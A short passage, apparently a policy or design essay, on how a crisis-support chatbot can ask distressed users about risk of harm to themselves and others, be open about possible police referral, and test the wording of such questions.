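The assistant can avoid accusing or singling out anybody by asking everyone in distress a single question about risk to themselves and to others. Clinicians routinely ask patients about both in the same assessment. Someone who answers "only myself" should get the same help as before, and no reviewer should open a file because the assistant asked. The question also makes it easier for a frightened parent or an exhausted carer to mention a thought they are ashamed of while there is still time to arrange help.

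A chatbot that asks users whether they might hurt someone else has to ask honestly. If a "yes" can lead to a call to the police, the company should say so where users will see it, and explain that an angry or unwanted thought isn't enough to prompt a call. Some people will then lie, but others will describe the thought because they want someone to stop them.

A user who has said that nobody else is in danger, and who keeps writing only about their own pain, shouldn't have to keep denying that they are violent. The assistant should ask only about the user unless the conversation gives it a reason to ask about others again, such as a new grievance, a belief that someone is plotting against them, or children in the house. A company could also test a combined question about suicide and harming others against one about suicide alone, and compare how many people answer and how many keep talking.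 If the combined question drives many people away, the assistant should start with suicide and ask about harming others only once another person comes up in the conversation.
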